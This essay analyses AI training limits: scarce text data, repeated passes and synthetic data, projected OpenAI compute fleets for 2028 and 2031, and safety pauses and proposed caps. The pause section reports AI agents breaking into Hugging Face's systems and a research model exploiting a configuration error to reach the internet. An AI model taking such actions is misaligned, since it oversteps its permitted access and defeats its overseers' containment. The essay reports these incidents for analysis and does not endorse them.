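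Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web had about 500 trillion words and would grow by 50% by 2030. That would bring it to about 750 trillion words, or somewhat more in tokens. A 5e28 FLOP training run at 240 tokens per active parameter would need more text than that, even if every page were good enough to use.

New writing won't close the gap, because growth of 50% over six years is about 7% a year, while the text needed nearly doubles each year on Nesov's compute trend. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) makes the same comparison with Common Crawl, which grows roughly linearly, and concludes that data is the long-run limit because compute is effectively unbounded. Calling compute effectively unbounded is too strong, given how hard it will be to supply chips, power and money through 2031. But the paper also points out that good code, mathematics, medical text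 and writing in languages other than English are especially scarce, which totals for the whole web don't show.

### Using the same text more than once

The simplest way to get more tokens is to train on the same text several times. Each complete pass through a dataset is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeated text helps. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

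They concluded that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, though Nesov reads their results as supporting about five. Later passes are worth less and less. They fitted this formula, where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first:

equivalent new tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

However many passes a developer makes, the total can never be worth more than 16 times the original text. Applied to the runs Nesov considers, the formula gives:

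| Different tokens | Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion | 5 | 200 trillion | 180 trillion |
| 46 trillion | 6 | 280 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 40 trillion | 10 | 400 trillion | 310 trillion |
| 100 trillion | 14 | 1,400 trillion | 970 trillion |
| 40 trillion | 35 | 1,400 trillion | 580 trillion |

Repeating text could supply most of the tokens needed for a 4e27 FLOP training run, even at 240 tokens per active parameter. For a 5e28 FLOP run, a developer would need to start with much more than 40 trillion tokens of decent text. Nesov thinks 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens might work somewhat, but probably not well.

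Newer experiments are less favorable to heavy repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text directly with new text and found that a second pass was nearly as good. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after about

2.7 × r^0.24 passes

That is about 5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10 passes at 240 tokens per parameter. Ten passes over 40 trillion tokens would then be as useful as about 220 trillion new tokens, instead of 310 trillion.

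They also found that repeating text too many times can make a model worse, which Muennighoff and colleagues' formula doesn't allow for. With one billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters performed best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion after about 4. When the amount of text grew along with the model, the best number of passes hardly changed, so the larger model's lower number wasn't due to its size alone.

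Their formula for the cost of repetition leaves an awkward question about sparse models. The cost depends on

z = (passes − 1) × parameters ÷ different tokens

A 4e27 FLOP run at 240 tokens per active parameter would have about 1.7 trillion active parameters and, if 1 in 32 parameters is active, roughly 53 trillion in total. For ten passes over 40 trillion tokens, counting only active parameters gives a z of about 0.4, at which repeating the text does negligible harm. Counting all parameters gives about 12, at which repetition would make the model far worse. Chai and Xiong tested only dense models, where the two counts are the same, so their results don't show which count is right. A sparse model has much more room to memorize its training text than a dense model with the same active count, so the active count may be too optimistic.

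Developers can limit the damage by choosing what to repeat. Chai and Xiong found that code loses value faster than books when repeated, and that repeating each piece many times in a row was much worse than spreading the repeats out. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to English text could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks in ordinary language. A reply under *Slowdown After 2028* points to another of their results, in which two passes over the better half of a dataset beat one pass over all of it.

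### Whether the results hold for very large datasets

Muennighoff and colleagues trained on at most 900 billion tokens, counting repeats, and a frontier dataset can be more than 40 times that size. A commenter on Nesov's essay argues that such datasets already repeat the same information in different words. For example, a model may learn little more about the Schrödinger equation from twenty differently worded explanations than from ten. If so, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens might stay useful for only one or two extra passes.

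Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws already include this effect, since they measure how much a model improves with more real text, however unoriginal that text is. The improvement gets smaller but continues. Another commenter suggested that it continues because rare facts and ideas keep appearing in larger datasets, and a model needs to see each one several times to learn it.

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the first commenter's concern. The paper measured how a document and its translation would each change a model's parameters. The two changes had little in common in weak models but were increasingly similar in more capable ones. Text that counts as new for a small model may therefore be close to a repeat for a large one.

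They also compared 192 million web documents that had already been through a filter for duplicates. The number of documents with a near-match in meaning rose predictably in small samples, then much faster in samples of more than about 10 million. They summarized the combined effect with a formula for how many of n documents act as independent examples:

effective documents = n ÷ (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

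K is the number of distinct meanings, and ρ rises from 0 to 1 as the model gets better at recognizing the same meaning in different words. With one billion meanings and ρ at 0.5, ten billion documents would count as only about 1.7 billion.

This makes the estimate that five passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text look less reliable for frontier models than for the small ones in the original experiments. It doesn't prove that repetition fails at 40 trillion tokens. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't train models large enough to recognize shared meaning well, so they used exact copies in place of texts with similar meaning, which they call a worst case. Their largest model had 344 million parameters.

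### Synthetic data and video

Developers can also add synthetic data, but results so far suggest it is less varied than human writing. When Kazdan and colleagues repeated their comparison on 44 million synthetic documents, near-matches began multiplying at about a tenth of the dataset size.

Synthetic text can also take more compute to produce than to train on. Suppose a developer keeps one token in 16, as in Dean's example for GPT-4o, and the generating model has the same number of active parameters, N, as the model being trained. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP, so each token kept takes 16 × 2N = 32N FLOP to produce. That is more than five times the 6N FLOP needed to train on it, before allowing for the lower hardware utilization of inference. A generating model a tenth the size would need only 3.2N FLOP per token kept, but its text might be less useful for training a larger model.

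Synthetic data looks most promising in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. One commenter on Nesov's essay describes a cycle in which reinforcement learning improves a model, the model writes solutions, a program checks them, and the developer pretrains the next model on those that pass. Whether the gains would continue over many cycles is unknown.

Video could add far more data, and Nesov expects developers to use some of their spare compute on it. Epoch AI thought images, video and audio together might triple the data available for training. But a language model may learn much less from a video token than from a text token. Another commenter, drawing on the AI researcher Yann LeCun, notes that today's methods work well for text partly because the model chooses each token from perhaps 65,000 options, while a video frame has vastly more possibilities. Video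 seems more likely to improve a model's understanding of the physical world than to make up for a lack of text about law or chemistry.

### What a shortage would do to compute budgets

A shortage of text wouldn't stop a developer from using 5e28 FLOP. With 200 trillion tokens, the developer could train a model with 42 trillion active parameters, at about 5 tokens per parameter. But that model would be extremely expensive to serve, and much of the compute would be used inefficiently because the model would be too large for the amount of text.

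Chai and Xiong's results give a rough idea of when extra pretraining would stop helping altogether. With one billion unique tokens, they predict the lowest loss for a model of 297 million parameters trained for 5.6 passes over the data. If model size grows in proportion to the dataset, 40 trillion tokens would support a dense model of 12 trillion parameters and a run of 1.6e28 FLOP, or 800 times GPT-4's training compute. Useful compute grows with the square of the dataset's size, because both the model and the number of training tokens grow with it, so 100 trillion tokens would support about 5,000 times GPT-4's compute.

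These figures are extrapolated from the results by a factor of at least 40,000. The true limits are probably higher, because Chai and Xiong didn't use weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small and reduces the harm from repetition. They cite other work in which strong weight decay, combined with averaging several models, let performance keep improving on a fixed dataset.

Well before developers reached such a limit, each extra FLOP of pretraining would improve models less than it does now, so they would have reason to move compute to RL and inference. RL doesn't need more web text because it produces its own tokens, though it does need suitable tasks and has diminishing returns of its own. Giving RL half the operations of a 5e28 FLOP run would also cut the text needed for pretraining from 1,400 trillion tokens to 1,000 trillion.

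## Worked compute budgets for 2028 and 2031

Chips, power, money and competing uses all limit the size of a training run, and one formula can combine them:

training compute = fleet × speed per chip × share given to the run × utilization × seconds of training

The scenarios below apply this formula to OpenAI, which has disclosed more about its capacity than its rivals have. They are original calculations, not forecasts from any source, and show only what follows from each set of assumptions.

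### The starting fleet

The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers has roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e. The 2025 estimate has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

If OpenAI had used its whole fleet for one BF16 run of three and a half months:

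- 1.7 million × 1e15 FLOP/s = 1.7e21 FLOP/s at peak
- 1.7e21 × 40% = 6.8e20 FLOP/s in practice
- 6.8e20 × 9.2 million seconds = about 6.3e27 FLOP

That is a little over 300 times GPT-4's training compute. A tenth of the fleet would give about 30 times, less than the 40 to 50 times estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Each million H100e adds about 184 times GPT-4's training compute to a run of this length.

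### Three growth paths

The scenarios differ in how quickly OpenAI's fleet grows:

- Fast growth: the fleet grows 4-fold a year through 2031, as it did in 2024 and 2025.
- Share ceiling: the fleet grows 4-fold a year until OpenAI has a quarter of the world's working AI chips, then 2.5-fold a year with the world's stock.
- Flat bill: the fleet follows the share-ceiling path until the end of 2028. OpenAI's yearly compute bill then stops rising, and the fleet grows 1.4-fold a year as chips get cheaper.

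The ceiling of a quarter of the world's chips is a judgment. Google owned about that share at the end of 2025, and OpenAI has to compete with Anthropic for new chips. If the worldwide stock starts at 16 million working H100e, OpenAI would reach the ceiling in late 2027.

The power figures are based on the assumption that the fleet's computing per watt improves 1.4-fold a year. The cost figures use Epoch AI's estimates of $38 billion to build 1 GW and $0.9 billion a year to operate it. With the building cost spread over five years at 5.75% interest, building and operating 1 GW costs about $10 billion a year.

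| Scenario | End of year | Fleet (H100e) | Power | Yearly cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 2028 | 110 million | 44 GW | $440 billion | Rejected |
| Share ceiling | 2028 | 63 million | 25 GW | $250 billion | Doubtful |
| Flat bill | 2028 | 63 million | 25 GW | $250 billion | Doubtful |
| Fast growth | 2031 | 7.1 billion | 1,030 GW | $10 trillion | Rejected |
| Share ceiling | 2031 | 980 million | 140 GW | $1.4 trillion | Rejected |
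| Flat bill | 2031 | 170 million | 25 GW | $250 billion | Plausible |

Fast growth to 2031 would require more chips than the world would have if its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, and more than twice the electricity the United States produces. On the share-ceiling path, one company would still use nearly 30% of US electricity. An economy transformed by AI could perhaps supply that much, but today's economy could not.

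The 2028 cost estimates are probably too low. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, when its capacity should average roughly 3.5 GW, or about $14 billion per GW a year. At that price, 25 GW would cost $350 billion a year. Even $250 billion is five times OpenAI's annualized revenue in late 2026 and more than Anthropic's 2028 revenue target.

A fleet with a flat yearly bill grows more slowly than one whose owner spends the same amount on new chips every year. With constant purchases, OpenAI would have about 290 million H100e in 2031, but its yearly bill would pass $500 billion because it would still be paying for most of its older chips. Even 170 million may be too high for a truly flat bill. If OpenAI kept every chip for five years, it could replace only the small part of its fleet that it had added by 2026, and would have about 100 million.

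### OpenAI's planned power

Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI at 5–6 GW at the end of 2026, which matches the fast-growth path. If OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 means 12 GW, the company would be slightly below the share-ceiling path, which reaches 14 GW.

OpenAI's announced plans for later years are smaller. *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports about 8 GW of IT capacity at a campus in Ohio, built in stages through 2032. This is probably the same project described in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), where the 10 GW figure would include cooling and other overheads. Project Camellia in Georgia would add 3.2 GW between 2028 and 2032, although the utility can cut the project's supply by up to 1 GW when demand is high.

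Adding both projects to 12 GW gives about 23 GW by 2032, close to the flat-bill scenario. OpenAI may build other sites, but the announced ones provide only about half the power that fast growth would need in 2028.

SpaceX's plans help show how quickly one company can build. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that Elon Musk is "highly confident" of adding 10 GW in 2027, and that outside analysts think this is possible if everything goes well. The company relies partly on temporary gas turbines at its Memphis site and has promised to phase them out by July 2027. By comparison, OpenAI would need to add about 11 GW in 2028 on the share-ceiling path and 29 GW under fast growth.

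If OpenAI had 12 GW at the end of 2027 and added 10 GW every year, it would have 52 GW at the end of 2031. That would support about 240 million H100e if efficiency started at the level projected for Meta's Hyperion site and improved 1.4-fold a year. This seems a reasonable upper case for 2031 if revenue can pay for it.

Local opposition could delay even the 2027 plan. In the November 2026 elections, voters in several states backed candidates who promised to slow or pause data-center construction. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom* reports that Texas, Georgia and Ohio together have more than 40% of planned US capacity, and that OpenAI's leaders discussed lowering their expectations for 2027.

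OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, then said the company would go ahead with its expansion, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. But its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, accepted that some projects might be late. The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres* cites a count of at least 45 US projects disrupted by local opposition in the second quarter of 2026. Projects already approved will mostly continue, so the effect may be larger in 2028 than in 2027.

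If the planned 12 GW arrived a year late, OpenAI would have about 30 million H100e at the end of 2028, half as many as on the share-ceiling path.

### What one run would get

By August 2026 OpenAI's fleet had probably reached about 4 million H100e, so the chips reported for Astra would have been about 6% of it. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that a future run will use a tenth of the fleet.

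A quarter is a reasonable high case because one run would then use about 7% of the year's computing, similar to the share of compute spending that went to OpenAI's final runs in 2024.

The table below splits each run's operations equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), as xAI appears to have done for Grok 4. RL uses chips less efficiently, so it takes about 64% of the chip time, and average utilization falls from 40% to 29%. All results are multiples of GPT-4's training compute in BF16.

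| Fleet | H100e in a tenth | Pretraining | RL | Total with a tenth | Total with a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028: 12 GW, a year late | 3 million | 200 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 2028: share ceiling or flat bill (doubtful) | 6.3 million | 420 | 420 | 840 | 2,100 |
| 2028: fast growth (rejected) | 11 million | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | 3,700 |
| 2031: flat bill | 17 million | 1,150 | 1,150 | 2,300 | 5,700 |
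| 2031: 10 GW added each year | 24 million | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 7,900 |
| 2031: share ceiling (rejected) | 98 million | 6,500 | 6,500 | 13,000 | 33,000 |
| 2031: fast growth (rejected) | 710 million | 48,000 | 48,000 | 96,000 | 240,000 |

These runs start at the end of the year, using the fleet available then, and finish the following spring. To finish by the end of 2028, a run would have to start in mid-September, when the share-ceiling fleet would be about a quarter smaller.

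OpenAI would also have to fit the run onto its sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE would have 2 million H100e at the start of 2028, twice as many as Abilene. Using all of it for three and a half months, OpenAI could pretrain a model with about 370 times GPT-4's compute, a little less than the 420 in the table. It could then do the RL at several other sites, since RL is easier to spread out. But both stages together would take much longer than three and a half months. To finish them in that time, OpenAI would need to link sites for pretraining as well, or use a site about as large as Meta's Hyperion.

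### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the share-ceiling result for 2028, 840 times GPT-4, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fleet in one run | 5% to 50% | 420 to 4,200 |
| Fleet growth from 2026 to 2028 | 2.5x to 4x a year | 360 to 1,500 |
| Number format | BF16 on Rubins to FP8 | 380 to 1,700 |
| Length of the run | 3 to 8.6 months | 720 to 2,100 |
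| RL's share of operations | 90% to none | 690 to 1,150 |

The 2028 budget depends most on the share of OpenAI's fleet given to one run. This assumption also has the least public evidence behind it, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its chips. The top of that range is possible, but a run that used half the fleet would leave much less for customers and research.

The number format matters nearly as much as fleet growth. Many of OpenAI's chips in 2028 will probably be Rubins, which are much faster in FP8 than in BF16, so the BF16 results above may be too high by up to a factor of 2.2. The uncertainty about the 2025 fleet makes no difference on this path, because OpenAI would reach a quarter of the world's chips before the end of 2028 even if it started with 1.25 million H100e.

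For 2031, the fleet's growth rate matters more than the share. After six years, a fleet growing 4-fold a year is 17 times as large as one growing 2.5-fold. Even if growth rates diverge only from 2029, a fleet growing 2.5-fold a year is almost six times as large in 2031 as one growing 1.4-fold.

Training compute could reach a very large multiple of GPT-4's even if rapid growth doesn't continue until 2031. On the flat-bill path, a run in FP8 with a quarter of the fleet would reach about 11,000 times GPT-4's compute. But OpenAI would have to accept the lower precision and use far more of its fleet for one model than it seems to have used for Astra.

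### Pauses and agreed limits

Developers can also hold back a run for safety reasons even when they have enough chips for it. OpenAI did this after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it had stopped RL for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

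In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the models.

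*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei says Anthropic put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". He says the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its parameters from theft.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date, but notes that Anthropic's October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic used the chips for later stages of training on models it had already pretrained. If so, Anthropic may have lost little computing to the delay.

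Pauses this short barely change the compute available by 2028, because suppliers keep installing chips. A chip fleet growing 4-fold a year gets 4% larger in 11 days and 17% larger in six weeks, so a run that starts six weeks late can be 17% larger using the same share of the fleet. Because of the delay, the developer's finished model at any given date is smaller than it would have been without the pause.

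| Delay | Reduction at 4x growth a year | At 2.5x | At 1.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Six weeks | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| 90 days | 29% | 20% | 8% |
| One year | 75% | 60% | 29% |

The percentages show how much smaller the largest run finished by a given date would be. They assume that the pause doesn't affect chip orders. A year without new models might well reduce revenue and make lenders more cautious, which would also slow the fleet's growth.

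Safeguards can have a longer-lasting effect on compute budgets. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If that ratio applied to all the attempts a model generates during RL, a run divided equally between pretraining and RL would need about 7% more chip time. The share-ceiling result for 2028 would then fall from 840 to about 780 times GPT-4.

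Many people at the AI companies want limits that apply to all developers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's own proposal on September 12.

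On November 30, Amodei asked Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training runs or releases. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become.

None of this was binding by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found no new laws or real enforcement, only a voluntary accord from September. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its requirements and startups couldn't. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

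The proposed wait wouldn't directly limit training compute, because a developer could keep pretraining with older models and human researchers. A power to block training runs could limit compute directly, if a government used it.

Unlike a pause, a cap on models would still apply after a developer had installed more chips. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, based on how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough. The article gives scores of 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models, where lower is better. It calls the score perplexity, but perplexity can't be below 1, so the figures are probably for a related measure such as loss.

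Pachocki hasn't proposed a first threshold. If developers agreed on one, it would mainly limit pretraining. Better methods would let them reach the same score with less compute each year, so the largest permitted pretraining run would shrink. RL can make a model more capable without improving its score, so developers would probably use the spare chips for RL.
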